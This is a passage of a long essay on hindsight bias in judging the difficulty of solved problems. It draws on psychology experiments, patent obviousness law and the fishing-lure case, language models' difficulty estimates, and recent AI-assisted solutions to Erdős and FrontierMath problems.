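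Students who failed an insight problem and saw its solution remembered giving themselves a better chance of solving it than they had, by 0.66 cm, or about 9% of the line. Those who failed and never saw the solution remembered giving themselves a worse chance than they had, by 0.60 cm, or about 8%. Ash and Wiley attribute the rise to a feeling of "I would have known that" and the fall to having been stuck. Failure at the mathematical problems may have had less effect because many students didn't notice it. In the second experiment, 39% of the mathematical attempts ended in a wrong answer that the student had circled as final, and only 16% ended with no answer.

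Students' memories of what had seemed important also changed, but only for insight problems. Students who solved one remembered their early ratings as closer to the correct approach than they had been. Students who failed one and never saw the solution remembered their ratings as further from it. Those who failed and then saw the solution showed no measurable change.

Suppose a researcher once gave two open problems the same chance of being solved, and failed to solve either. Someone else then publishes a solution to one of them. If research problems work like the insight problems, the researcher will remember the solved problem as more promising than it looked at the time and the open one as less promising, so the two will seem to have differed in difficulty from the start. With the students' figures, two marks in the middle of the line, at 3.65 cm, would be remembered as 4.31 cm for the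 solved problem and 3.05 cm for the open one.

People could therefore come to believe that the solved problems were always the easy ones, even if nobody could have distinguished them from the unsolved ones beforehand. They might be right, since easier problems do tend to get solved first. But remembering that the solved problems seemed easier beforehand is weak evidence, because hindsight bias would produce that memory whether or not they were easier.

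The two experiments used different students from the same pool, and Ash and Wiley did not randomly decide which students saw the solutions. The 95% confidence intervals for the two changes lie on opposite sides of zero, so the difference between the changes is probably not due to chance. However, it is based on only four insight problems, and neither change was significant when the researchers averaged by problem instead of by student.

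### Money, feedback and expertise

If carelessness causes some of these errors, paying people to be accurate should reduce them. Camerer and colleagues tested this for the curse of knowledge. They had 51 business students read reports from the start of 1980 on eight companies and predict each company's earnings for that year. Other students saw the same reports with the real 1980 earnings filled in and had to guess the first group's average prediction. They earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of that average.

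People who knew the real earnings still made guesses that were too close to those earnings. Students who made the same guesses without knowing the real earnings showed no such bias, so this knowledge must have caused it. Telling people the correct average after each guess did not reduce the bias either, although only 13 people received this feedback and 19 did not.

One of the reports shows how the bias can arise. Diamond Shamrock earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had lowered the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. This remark stands out only because it explains the rise, and a reader in January 1980 had no reason to choose it over the rest of the page. But someone who knows about the $3.66 can easily think that any careful reader would have added the 30 cents back. Similarly, the one old paper that turned out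 to contain the key to a problem can seem to have always been the obvious place to start.

Trading reduced the bias by about half. Camerer and colleagues let groups of nine students who knew the companies' real earnings buy and sell assets. Each asset paid out the first group's average prediction, so someone who overestimated that prediction would pay too much. The less biased traders tended to know that they were less biased, and they made slightly more than their share of the bids, offers and trades, so prices moved towards the correct value. The reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies.

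A market like this needs a correct answer to settle the bets. Here, the answer was a set of predictions that other people had made without knowing the earnings. For most solved research problems, nobody collected such predictions, so there would be no way to settle the bets.

Feedback had more effect when people could use it to choose a different guesser. In each of six rounds, Loewenstein and colleagues let students base their pay on either a guesser who knew the difference between the two photographs or one who didn't. From the third round on, the students learned after each choice how many people had spotted the difference. The share who chose an informed guesser fell from 32% in the third round to 19% in the sixth. The students may have found it easier to learn that informed guessers do badly than to remove the bias from their own guesses.

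Expertise can make people worse at predicting how beginners will do. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Pamela Hinds in which experts on a piece of telephone equipment were worse than people with intermediate experience at predicting how long novices would take to learn its basics. People who have learned something recently may remember more of what confused them. To judge how hard a solved research problem was, it may therefore help to ask someone who got partway to the solution, as well as the leading authority on the problem.

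### From minutes to years

Most of these tasks took between a few seconds and ten minutes, and most of the participants were students, so applying the results to research problems that took years is an extrapolation. There is a little evidence from professionals, but it concerns medical diagnosis, which is still much closer to solving a puzzle than to a decade of research. Camerer and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which public discussions of medical cases made doctors think the diseases had been easier to diagnose than they were.

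The bias could be smaller for research. Someone who spent six years on a problem is unlikely to forget that it was hard, and may have notebooks full of failed attempts. The effort behind some solutions is also obvious, as with a proof of several hundred pages.

The effect could also be larger. A published solution usually leaves out the dead ends, so later readers see even less of the difficulty than someone who watched the work. A researcher who underestimates how hard an old problem was may never learn of the mistake, whereas Loewenstein's students learned the true figure within minutes.

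The experiments therefore give good reason to suspect that people underestimate the difficulty of research problems with short, surprising solutions, but they don't show how much to correct for this. The students who knew the puzzle's answer guessed about half the real average time. That result does not justify doubling a mathematician's estimate of how long a proof should have taken.

### Language models as judges of difficulty

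A language model may seem a better judge of difficulty than a person because it has no career or reputation to protect and can rate thousands of problems in an afternoon. Researchers have tested how well models judge the difficulty of exam questions, using records of students' answers to show how hard each question was.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compares two ways of using 21 models to estimate how hard questions are for students. One is to ask a model directly. The other is to treat the models as a class of students and infer each question's difficulty from which models get it wrong. The inferred difficulty matched the students' results even less well than the stated estimates did. Its correlation with those results was only 0.386 (where 1 is a perfect match) in one set of questions, and the match was worse for questions about factual knowledge. More than 90% of the models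 could answer about a third of the questions that were hardest for people. So many models answered over half of all the questions correctly that their results were little help in telling which of those were harder.

The paper calls this the curse of knowledge, but the comparison with people is loose. A student who has read a puzzle's answer misjudges how hard it is to find, whereas a model that answers an exam question without help may simply find the question easy. The same question can still be hard for a seventeen-year-old, so the mistake is to judge its difficulty for students by the model's success. Telling the models to answer like weaker students did not solve this, because highly capable models still gave correct answers where a struggling student would have made a typical mistake.

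Stated estimates of difficulty can also be inaccurate. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) had models sort questions from a large reading and writing test by difficulty. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, did best, with an agreement score of 0.578. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and large errors lower the score more than small ones. All the models had trouble identifying the hard questions, and the more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty, so a more capable model may be worse at judging what people find hard.

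Neither paper tested research problems, but a model used to judge those will probably have similar trouble, particularly because the hard cases are the ones of interest. If the problem is a famous solved one, the model's training text probably also contains the solution and years of commentary on why it works. Asking the model to ignore all this is like Fischhoff's instruction to ignore the ending of the story, which did little for his students. Whether it works better on a model would need to be tested.

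A model trained only on text from before the solution would not have the answer. It could still be much better or worse at the problem than the people of the time, so its success or failure would not show how hard the problem was for them. Before relying on any model's estimates of difficulty, one could compare them with recorded human success rates that are absent from its training text. The test should include many problems that most people failed.

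## Reconstructing what was known before the solution

Patent examiners and judges routinely assess solved problems, and the law gives them rules for doing it. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time. The invention must be new. It must also not have been obvious beforehand, because someone else would soon have made an obvious advance anyway. Examiners and judges always decide after the invention has been made, sometimes many years later. In 1882, the US Supreme Court remarked that once an invention has succeeded, anyone may think they could have done it too.

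### The skilled person, the prior art and the date

US law asks whether an invention would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in its technical field, an imaginary person who is competent rather than brilliant. Courts compare the invention with the prior art, meaning whatever was already public, such as earlier patents, articles and products. Karshtedt (2021) explains in *Nonobviousness* that current law makes this comparison as of the day the inventor effectively filed the application. The older law used the time of the invention.

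These rules specify a solver, the available methods and a date, but not how hard an invention has to be. Gregory Mandel, a law professor at Temple University, points out in *The Non-Obvious Problem* (2008) that the Supreme Court has never defined the standard. He proposes judging obviousness by how probable the invention would have been for a skilled person working on the problem. He also separates inventions that are hard to think of from those that are hard to carry out. Post-it notes were easy to make once someone had the idea, whereas an HIV vaccine is easy to think of but hard to make.

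Eisenberg (2004), in *Obvious to Whom?*, explains that an invention looks too obvious to someone judging it from too late a date, and too impressive to someone with too little skill in the field. A judge who has never worked with plastics may admire a step that any plastics engineer would take routinely. Written records don't fully solve this, because working engineers know a great deal that nobody publishes. Someone who corrects only for hindsight may therefore overrate the difficulty.

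In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court told courts to establish the prior art, how the invention differs from it, and the level of ordinary skill. It also let them consider secondary considerations, such as commercial success, a long-felt need and the failure of others. If people had wanted a solution for twenty years, had the necessary materials and still failed to find it, it probably wasn't obvious. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the invention.

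This evidence can still mislead. A product may sell well because of its advertising, and a need may go unmet because a necessary component didn't exist until recently. The Harvard Law Review's *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2007) concludes that secondary considerations involve too many such complications to correct hindsight bias adequately. The next section covers failed attempts in mathematics, which need the same care.

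The European Patent Office uses a more structured test, the problem-solution approach. The examiner picks the closest prior art, works out what the invention does that the prior art doesn't, and restates that difference as a technical problem. The examiner then asks whether a skilled person who started from the closest prior art and faced this problem would have arrived at the invention. Showing that the person could have arrived at it isn't enough, because they may have had no reason to try.

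Suppose the invention is a soft plastic fishing lure containing salt, and the closest prior art is a plastic lure with a scented oil. If the salt makes fish hold on to the lure longer, the problem is how to make fish hold on longer. An examiner who asks how to make a plastic lure taste salty has included part of the solution in the problem. The European Patent Office's guidelines forbid such hints, but the examiner still has to read about the invention before writing the problem.

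### Mandel's experiments with mock jurors

In two studies, *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006) and *Patently Non-Obvious II* (2007), Mandel tested whether such judgments suffer from hindsight bias. He later described the design in *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016). He adapted scenarios from real court cases, choosing inventions that a layperson could understand and whose obviousness was open to dispute. People acting as jurors read about a technical field, its prior art and a problem an inventor was working on. One group then judged whether a solution was obvious. Another group read the same text plus a sentence that revealed the invention.

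One scenario was about a new fishing lure and another about a baseball for teaching people to pitch. The baseball probably comes from *McGinley v. Franklin Sports*, a case about a ball with marks showing where to put the fingers. An earlier patent had also shown finger positions on a ball, but without separate sets of marks for left-handed and right-handed students. The parties disputed whether such differences were enough for a patent.

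In the 2007 study, Mandel also varied whether the prior art contained an explicit suggestion to combine its elements. Zura (2006), in *Experimenting With KSR v. Teleflex*, reports those figures. The shares of people who judged the solution obvious were:

| Scenario | Invention not revealed | Invention revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing lure | 23% | 54% |
| Baseball, two studies combined | 34% | 71% |
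| 2007 study, no suggestion in the prior art | 42% | 71% |
| 2007 study, suggestion in the prior art | 49% | 85% |

The combined baseball figures probably include the 2007 group whose prior art had no suggestion, so the four rows are not independent results. Still, in every row, one sentence changed the verdict of roughly a third of the jurors.

A yes-or-no verdict can exaggerate a small change of opinion, because many people may be close to the dividing line. The bias in these scenarios was large even after allowing for this. If people's impressions of obviousness follow a bell curve, and everyone whose impression is above the same point answers "obvious", the shifts in the table correspond to between about 0.8 and 1.1 standard deviations. That is two to three times the average effect of 0.39 that Guilbault and colleagues found across many kinds of task.

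Mandel also considers it larger than in other legal judgments, where studies found that 24% to 34% of jurors or judges changed their decision. This is less certain, because the lure's gap of 31 points falls inside that range and the combined baseball gap of 37 is only just above it.

The experiments don't show which group was right. Neither group was made up of lure makers or baseball coaches, and a juror who can't think of any solution may wrongly assume that a specialist couldn't either. Seeing the invention can also inform the judgment, because it shows how small a change was enough. But the experiments show that people who have seen an invention shouldn't assume they would have given the same verdict before seeing it.

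*Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (Zura, 2006) reports that people who knew the invention and called it obvious were more confident than those who hadn't seen it. Jurors were no less biased when they decided as a group. So a confident, unanimous panel may judge no better than one person with the same information.

### Jury instructions and the suggestion test

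Mandel gave some of the jurors instructions, modelled on those real courts use, that warned them against hindsight. These instructions made no significant difference. Instructions based on the *Graham* framework didn't help either.

He also tested the main safeguard developed by the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents. Under the court's test, an invention that combined existing parts was obvious only if something had taught, suggested or motivated the combination. Anyone who called such an invention obvious therefore had to say what would have led a skilled person to it. Critics thought the test too generous to inventors, because engineers don't write down suggestions that seem too obvious to mention. According to Zura's summary, Mandel replied that the court also accepted unwritten suggestions from the nature of the problem or from the skilled person's general knowledge.

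In the 2007 study, instructing jurors in this test didn't significantly reduce their hindsight bias, which was the test's purpose. It also didn't make them significantly more likely to accept an invention as non-obvious when the prior art contained no suggestion, which critics had feared. Mandel still wanted to keep the test, partly because it might help with complex technology, which his simple scenarios left out. That is possible, but his experiments give no evidence for it.

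The suggestion seems to have had a larger effect on people who knew the invention. It raised the share who found the solution obvious from 71% to 85% among those people, and from 42% to 49% among those who didn't know it. The difference may be due to chance, but it fits Fischhoff's finding that students who knew how a war had ended gave more weight to the facts that pointed to that ending.

### What the Supreme Court did in KSR v. Teleflex

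The suggestion test reached the Supreme Court in a dispute over car pedals. Teleflex held the rights to a patent on an adjustable pedal with an electronic sensor on its fixed pivot. Its competitor KSR sold General Motors adjustable pedals with a standard sensor attached. When Teleflex sued, KSR argued that the combination was obvious. Earlier patents showed an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, an adjustable pedal with a sensor in the footpad, and a sensor on a fixed part of a pedal. The trial court agreed with KSR. The Federal Circuit set that decision aside because the trial court had not identified a specific enough reason to combine the parts.

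In 2007 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with KSR. It kept the suggestion test as a helpful guide but ruled that the Federal Circuit had applied it too rigidly. It held that any known need in the industry can be a reason to combine existing parts, and that the skilled person has ordinary creativity. If there is demand for a solution and only a limited number of predictable options, a skilled person will try them, and a success may well have been obvious. The Court acknowledged the danger of hindsight but thought the Federal Circuit had let its worry about hindsight override common sense.

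The Court may have been right about the pedal. Carmakers had largely switched to computer-controlled engines in the mid-1990s, so they needed pedals with sensors, and a pedal doesn't have many fixed parts to put one on. But the Court's reasoning moves from one earlier patent to the next until it reaches the pivot, and those steps are much easier to find for someone who already knows the solution. In *Another Missed Opportunity* (2008), Mandel criticised the Court for failing to take hindsight bias seriously. The rule about a limited number of options is particularly vulnerable to this bias, because applying it means counting the options that were open at the time.

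### Why the alternatives become hard to see

Tan (2022), in *The Road Not Taken*, argues that evaluators who know which technical path worked undercount the paths that seemed plausible beforehand. Inventors in unfamiliar territory face many possible paths and can learn little from existing knowledge about which will succeed. An evaluator who knows the successful path struggles to see why anyone would have preferred another, so the invention seems more obvious than it was.

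Tan predicts that evaluators are more likely to overestimate how obvious an invention was if it came from an unfamiliar area, even though inventors had the least guidance there. This is because evaluators forget more of the alternatives in such an area than in a well-understood one, where there was less uncertainty to begin with.

Tan tested this with accepted and rejected patent applications. When an examiner rejects an application as obvious, the applicant can object in writing, and the examiner sometimes withdraws the rejection. Tan collected these objections and reversals by hand from the text of the files. A reversal is a sign that the examiner first overestimated how obvious the invention was. The theory predicts more such errors where inventors had ventured further from familiar technology, and the evidence supported this.

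Unlike Mandel's experiments, the files record real decisions by professionals. However, Tan couldn't assign inventions to familiar and unfamiliar areas at random. Examiners may also make more mistakes in unfamiliar areas because they know less about them, and they may withdraw a rejection because a persistent applicant has worn them down. The files are therefore good evidence that examiners' first judgments of obviousness can be too harsh, but weaker evidence that forgotten alternatives are the reason.

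### How well the remedies work

Warnings are the easiest remedy to try, but they mostly fail. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Special instructions for people who knew about the flood did not significantly reduce the bias. Fischhoff (2025), in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. The general warning about anagrams in the previous section also failed.

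The timing of a warning about hindsight may matter. JD Supra's *Pre-Instruct Your Jurors on Hindsight* describes a test with 132 mock jurors in which a warning before the evidence lowered their estimates of how likely the outcome had been. Courts usually give such warnings at the end, when jurors may already have made up their minds. But a lower estimate is better only if it is closer to the estimates of people who don't know the outcome, and a strong warning could push it below those.

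In another study, mock jurors were less biased after a defence lawyer accused the other side of inviting them to be "Monday morning quarterbacks", people who know on Monday what the team should have done on Sunday. Zura reports that this didn't reduce bias in a patent scenario.

Listing reasons why something else might have happened is more promising, because it reminds people of some of the alternatives they overlook in hindsight. But it can also increase hindsight bias, as it did for the people who struggled to list ten such reasons. Sanna and Schwarz, in *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment*, likewise warn that this can happen when alternatives are hard to think of. An assessor should therefore ask for two other ways to solve a problem rather than ten.

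If Tan is right, the alternatives are hardest to recall in the unfamiliar areas where assessors most need them. Taking them from documents of the time is safer than asking people to remember them. An assessor who finds four rival approaches in old journals doesn't have to infer anything from how hard it is to think them up.

Expertise reduces hindsight bias only partly, if at all. Mandel later compared decisions by the US patent office and the courts, and found only some potential support for the idea that technically trained people are slightly less biased.

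The most direct remedy is to ask people who haven't seen the solution. Mandel proposed splitting the jury's decision in a trial into two stages. Before the trial, a judge would settle which prior art was relevant and what problem the invention solved. The jury would hear about these and the skilled person's abilities, without any mention of the invention. If the jurors found that no solution was obvious, that would settle the matter, because the inventor's solution couldn't have been obvious either. Otherwise, they would learn what the invention was and decide whether it was obvious. They would also write down reasons why it might not have been.

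This keeps the invention from the jurors, at least at first, but not from the judge. Someone who knows the answer still selects the documents and words the problem, and those choices may lead the jury straight to the invention. The jurors also still lack a specialist's skill. Eisenberg suggests that the patent office consult people who currently work in the field, which would help with skill, but some of them may already have seen the invention or compete with its owner.

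### A procedure, tried on a fishing lure

Combining the better remedies gives a procedure for any solved problem:

1. Fix the date from which to judge the problem.
2. List the methods and facts available on that date.
3. List the approaches that people then thought promising, and their reasons.
4. Ask someone capable who doesn't know the answer how they would proceed.
5. Only then look at the solution.

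Whoever already knows the solution should leave as much of the first four steps as possible to somebody who doesn't.

Mandel's fishing lure makes a good test because it probably comes from a case with a detailed record, *Arkie Lures, Inc. v. Gene Larew Tackle, Inc.* (1997). The case concerned a soft plastic lure with salt mixed into it. A fish that tastes salt keeps the lure in its mouth longer, which gives the angler more time to set the hook. Capable judges disagreed about the same evidence. The trial judge found the lure obvious, but the appeals court reversed that finding by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Pauline Newman.

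The difficulty should be judged from the time when Gene Larew, a retired engineer, was working on the lure, some time before he got his patent in 1985. By the 1997 appeal, people in the trade had testified that the lure had revolutionised their industry, so someone judging from that date would find salted plastic ordinary. Too early a date makes the problem look harder than it was. The industry's main moulding process dates from the 1970s, so the lure would have been harder to manufacture in 1960 than it was for Larew.

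Anglers already had soft plastic lures, plastic lures with scented additives, and salty baits such as salted pork rind and salted minnows. A 1963 patent described a fishing fly with yeast and salt baked into squirrel hair, and a 1972 book described salt as an attractor. Nobody had published a design for a plastic lure containing salt.

Anyone who reads this list will probably think immediately of combining salt and plastic, partly because both sides in the lawsuit searched for documents about salt and plastic. A lure maker at the time would have met these facts among everything else in an extensive literature on colours, shapes, scents and movement. The person compiling the list could avoid giving the answer away by collecting every patent and article on lures from the preceding fifteen years, without knowing which ones will matter. Even that list would omit what lure makers knew but never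 wrote down, so it could make the problem look harder than it was.

Judging from the record, people thought scents and natural flavours were promising. One patent recommended an organic attractant that would mix with the liquid plastic. Salt in plastic had a poor reputation. Two specialists, one of whom had helped develop the moulding process, testified that they had expected salt to roughen the surface and weaken the lure. They also reported fears that mixing the ingredients could cause an explosion. Manufacturers had turned Larew away even though he had already made samples by hand.

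The specialists' testimony may be unreliable because they gave it in a lawsuit, on Larew's behalf, years after the events. They may have remembered more scepticism than they had felt, particularly if the lure's success astonished them. A rejection letter from a manufacturer would be better evidence. The absence of earlier salted lures could mean that lure makers thought the idea wouldn't work, or that nobody expected enough customers to make it worth trying. The trial judge's view was closer to the second explanation.

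Old documents also need interpreting. The patent recommended an attractant that mixes with the plastic. Newman read this as a strong caution against additives like salt, while Judge Michel, who dissented, read it as only a preference. Both judges knew about the successful lure. It would have been better to ask a lure maker who had never heard of salted plastic what the patent advised.

The next step is to give such a person the list and the problem. Asking "How would you get a fish to hold on to a plastic lure for longer?" tests whether they think of salt. Asking "How would you make a plastic lure that stays salty?" gives them that idea and tests only whether they can carry it out. An invention can be hard in either way, so it makes sense to ask both questions in that order and to have people estimate how likely each approach is to work before they see the next question.

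The right people would be hard to find today because most lure makers know about salted lures. A chemist who never fishes would understand the plastic but might not know why taste matters, and so could make the problem seem harder than it was for lure makers. Asking only a few people would also leave a lot of uncertainty. If two out of ten people propose salt, the true share among similar people could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%.

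The assessor should look at the solution last and leave the earlier lists unchanged. If the solution brings to mind a relevant document that the search missed, the assessor should list it separately as a late addition. Otherwise, the original list will gradually turn into a set of reasons why the solution was bound to be found.

Michel's dissent contains a small example of the danger. He argued that salt stays mixed with plastic long enough to pour the lures, and cited the success of the salted lures as evidence. This evidence is sound, but Larew's contemporaries didn't have it. Michel's better arguments included that salt was a known attractor and that lure makers already put other substances in plastic. Those facts were available before the lure existed, so they belong in the reconstruction.

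The record suggests that a sample of the salted lure took little effort to make, but that people in the trade thought the product was unlikely to work. An assessor who had seen only the finished lure could easily have judged the effort correctly without realizing that people had doubted the lure would work.

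## Using evidence of difficulty from before the solution

The main surviving evidence of what lure makers thought about salt is testimony they gave years later. Mathematicians leave better records because they publish lists of open problems, partial results and occasionally forecasts, all with dates, and nobody can quietly revise these once a solution appears. But each kind of record measures something slightly different from difficulty.

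### Years, attempts and prizes

How long a problem was open is the easiest evidence of its difficulty to look up, but also the least reliable. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues more than 1,200 of them online. When an OpenAI model solved one in January 2026, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned against reading much into its age. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports his explanation that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that nobody ever seriously studied many of the easier ones. So a problem may have stayed open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried to solve it.

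Some problems listed as open have already been solved. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who worked with his friend Liam Price, announced an AI solution to Erdős problem 333. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* tells this story and also describes how a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 problems that the catalogue listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

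The number of serious attempts is better evidence, because it measures work and not just time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, collects such numbers for a set of unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. The mathematicians who contributed the problems estimated how many people had seriously tried each one, and their estimates in *FrontierMath*, the post that launched the set in early 2026, range from 2–4 to 50–100. These estimates rely on memory because mathematicians rarely publish failures, and a "serious attempt" can last an afternoon or a year.

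The time a problem stays open can differ greatly from the work it takes to solve. In 1983, the Russian mathematician Yurii Nesterov invented a fast method for finding the lowest point of a function, but he couldn't prove that it always settles on an answer. Ernest Ryu of UCLA, who had tried a few times before, proved it in 2025 with ChatGPT's help. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, a simplified version took him about 12 hours over three days, and the full result took a few more days. He said afterwards that it wasn't the most creative or complicated thing, "but certainly it wasn't that easy." The 42 years exaggerate the difficulty, since Ryu could think of only about ten people who would very much appreciate a solution. But Ryu had also made earlier attempts and used a tool that nobody had in 1983, so the problem was harder than 12 hours suggests.

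A failure by someone who knows the relevant methods is stronger evidence of difficulty than a failure by a beginner, although ten specialists with the same training may all fail for the same reason.

A prize is a rough rating of a problem by the person offering it. Erdős promised $10 or $25 for some solutions and thousands of dollars for problems he considered important or difficult, so a large prize could reflect either. Large prizes also attract attempts, so a famous prize going unclaimed for decades is better evidence of difficulty than the amount initially offered.

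### Partial results and expert estimates

Partial results show how far a particular method has taken people. They can say very little about how far away a solution is.

The prime number theorem is a good example. It states that the ratio of the number of primes below x to x/ln x approaches 1 as x grows. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and x/ln x gives about 72,382, so the ratio is 1.08. In *The Elementary Proof of the Prime Number Theorem*, Goldfeld describes the slow progress toward a proof. In 1852 Pafnuty Chebyshev proved that the ratio stays between about 0.921 and 1.106 for all large enough x. Forty years later James Joseph Sylvester had narrowed this to between 0.956 and 1.045.

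That looks close to 1, but Sylvester didn't think a proof was near. He wrote that mathematics would probably have to wait for someone as far above Chebyshev as Chebyshev was above ordinary people. Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin each proved the theorem four years later, in 1896, using complex analysis (the calculus of functions of complex numbers) instead of refining the old bounds. Sylvester was probably right that refining those bounds would never produce a proof, but he mistook the difficulty of one method for the difficulty of the theorem.

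An expert's explicit estimate avoids some of these problems because it is about difficulty itself. Epoch AI asked its contributors how long the mathematician best able to solve each problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of solving it. The answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Contributors stressed that their guesses might be no better than noise, while Epoch thought that such a wide range must carry some information. A problem with a guess of five years is probably harder than one with a guess of two weeks, even if neither number should be taken literally.

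### The Ramsey-style hypergraph problem

One of Epoch's problems has an unusually complete record from before its solution. It comes from *Choosing between incompatible ideals* (Brian and Larson, 2019) and concerns hypergraphs, which are sets of points together with some chosen groups of those points. Every point must belong to at least one group. The aim is to have as many points as possible while ensuring that, for any selection of groups, at most n points belong to exactly one of the selected groups.

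With a limit of 2, three points are possible, for example with the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Picking one group gives a count of 2. Picking both also gives 2, because point 2 belongs to both groups and drops out. Four points are impossible, so the largest number for n = 2, written H(2), is 3. For n = 20, mathematicians knew only that H(20) was between 64 and 71. For very large n, Brian and Larson's lower bound was about 72% of their upper bound.

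Epoch AI asked first for a hypergraph with 66 points for n = 20, and then for a general method that would beat the old lower bound by a constant factor. Its accompanying write-up, *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, lists what people had tried. A master's student, Jacob Page, had improved the lower bound for most values of n in 2021, but only slightly. In 2022 an undergraduate, Lauren Ostrea, had settled n = 7 with a program that ran overnight. Trying every plausible hypergraph even for n = 15 would take about 10^138 years on the fastest computers. The consensus seemed to be that any real improvement needed "some kind of conceptual breakthrough," though the people involved suspected that the lower bound was weaker than the upper bound.

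Will Brian also filled in an assessment. He thought that about ten mathematicians knew the problem well, that 5–10 had made a serious attempt, and that an expert would need 1–3 months to solve it. He rated a solution as moderately interesting, publishable in a standard specialist journal, and fairly likely to lead to more mathematics.

The failed attempts are consistent with the estimate of 1–3 months. Suppose an expert needs eight weeks for an even chance of solving the problem, and has the same chance of solving it in each further week of work. If five such experts each spent two weeks on it, ten weeks in total, the chance that they all failed would be 0.5^(10/8), or about 42%. Several people can therefore fail at a moderately hard problem because none of them spent enough time on it.

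In March 2026 Epoch announced that Barreto and Price had obtained a solution from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. The solution did more than Epoch had asked. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, a computer-checked version of the construction, gives a lower bound that matches Brian and Larson's upper bound in its main term, so mathematicians now know how fast H(n) grows. Epoch then gave the problem to other models, four times each, and reports two successes each for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and one for Opus 4.6. Three other models, including the earlier GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, failed in all 12 attempts. The problem had become much easier for AI models within months, but that doesn't change the estimate for a human expert.

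Brian called the solution exciting and said he had previously wondered whether such an approach might work, "but it seemed hard to work out." This memory may reflect hindsight bias, but the write-up partly supports it, because it had already described the proof of the lower bound as somewhat coarse and inefficient. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* pointed out that his plan to publish the result matched his earlier assessment. So Brian, who had recorded a forecast, didn't re-rate the problem after it was solved.

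On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI removed the problem from the set because, "in hindsight," it had not met the minimum standard of notability. Epoch AI gave no further explanation in its change log.

There are good reasons to suspect hindsight bias here. The launch post had called the set a preregistration of how interesting the problems were, and had listed in advance the caveats that might apply to an AI solution. Humans might have supplied the main idea, the solution might have relied mostly on an existing result, an enormous computer search might have replaced insight, the checking program might have accepted something too weak, or the problems might be of a kind that suits AI. The list didn't include the possibility that a problem wasn't notable after all. In March, Epoch had removed another problem, which also had an AI-generated solution, because a solution wouldn't be publishable in its own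 right. The log doesn't show that Epoch removed any unsolved problem for being too minor.

But the removal may also have been a reasonable correction. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, from the same month, even a problem in the lowest tier must be at least ten years old, and two independent teams must have worked on it. The hypergraph problem came from a 2019 paper, and several of the recorded attempts were by Brian, his co-author or students, so they were hardly independent. It would have failed this test even if nobody had solved it. The process had also changed since the launch, when contributors rated their own problems. By July, a board of three mathematicians was reviewing them.

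The age rule makes a correction the more likely explanation, provided Epoch also applied it to the unsolved problems. If Epoch re-examined only the problems that AI had solved, even a sound rule would remove AI successes and leave equally minor unsolved problems in place. The best check would be for mathematicians to apply the rule to the whole original set without knowing which problems had been solved.

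Either way, Epoch re-rated the problem's importance, not its difficulty. It didn't withdraw the estimate of 1–3 months or the count of 5–10 attempts. Someone who hears that the problem was removed as not notable and concludes that it turned out to be easy is inferring something Epoch never claimed.

### Erdős problem 1196 and the shared wrong turn

The experts did revise their view of how hard Price's next problem was. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, like the set of all primes. The score of such a set is the sum of 1/(n log n) over every member n, which is about 1.64 for the primes. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if all the members are very large, the score can't be much more than 1. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had proved a limit of about 1.399. In April 2026 Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics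 and didn't know the problem's history, gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro, which proved the conjecture in about 80 minutes.

The idea behind the proof is short. A chain of numbers in which each divides the one before, such as 12, 4, 2, 1, can contain at most one member of a primitive set. If a random process generates such chains, and a chain contains each large number n with a probability of about 1/(n log n), then the probability that it contains a member of the set is about equal to the set's score. Since no probability can be more than 1, the score can't be much more than 1.

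The proof depends on choosing the right random process. Earlier work had in effect always divided a number by its largest prime factor, so 12 always became 4. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), which developed the proof, instead divides 12 by 3 with a probability of 44%, and by 2 or by 4 with a probability of 28% each. These probabilities come from a standard function in number theory.

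Tao told Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that the people who had looked at the problem had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one." He said the problem was "maybe easier than expected" and that there had been some kind of mental block. The old approach had produced the limit of 1.399 and Lichtman's 2022 proof of a related conjecture about the primes, but it had not reached 1. Lichtman had wanted to extend it by tracking more and more prime factors, but the resulting optimisation problems grew more complicated with every factor.

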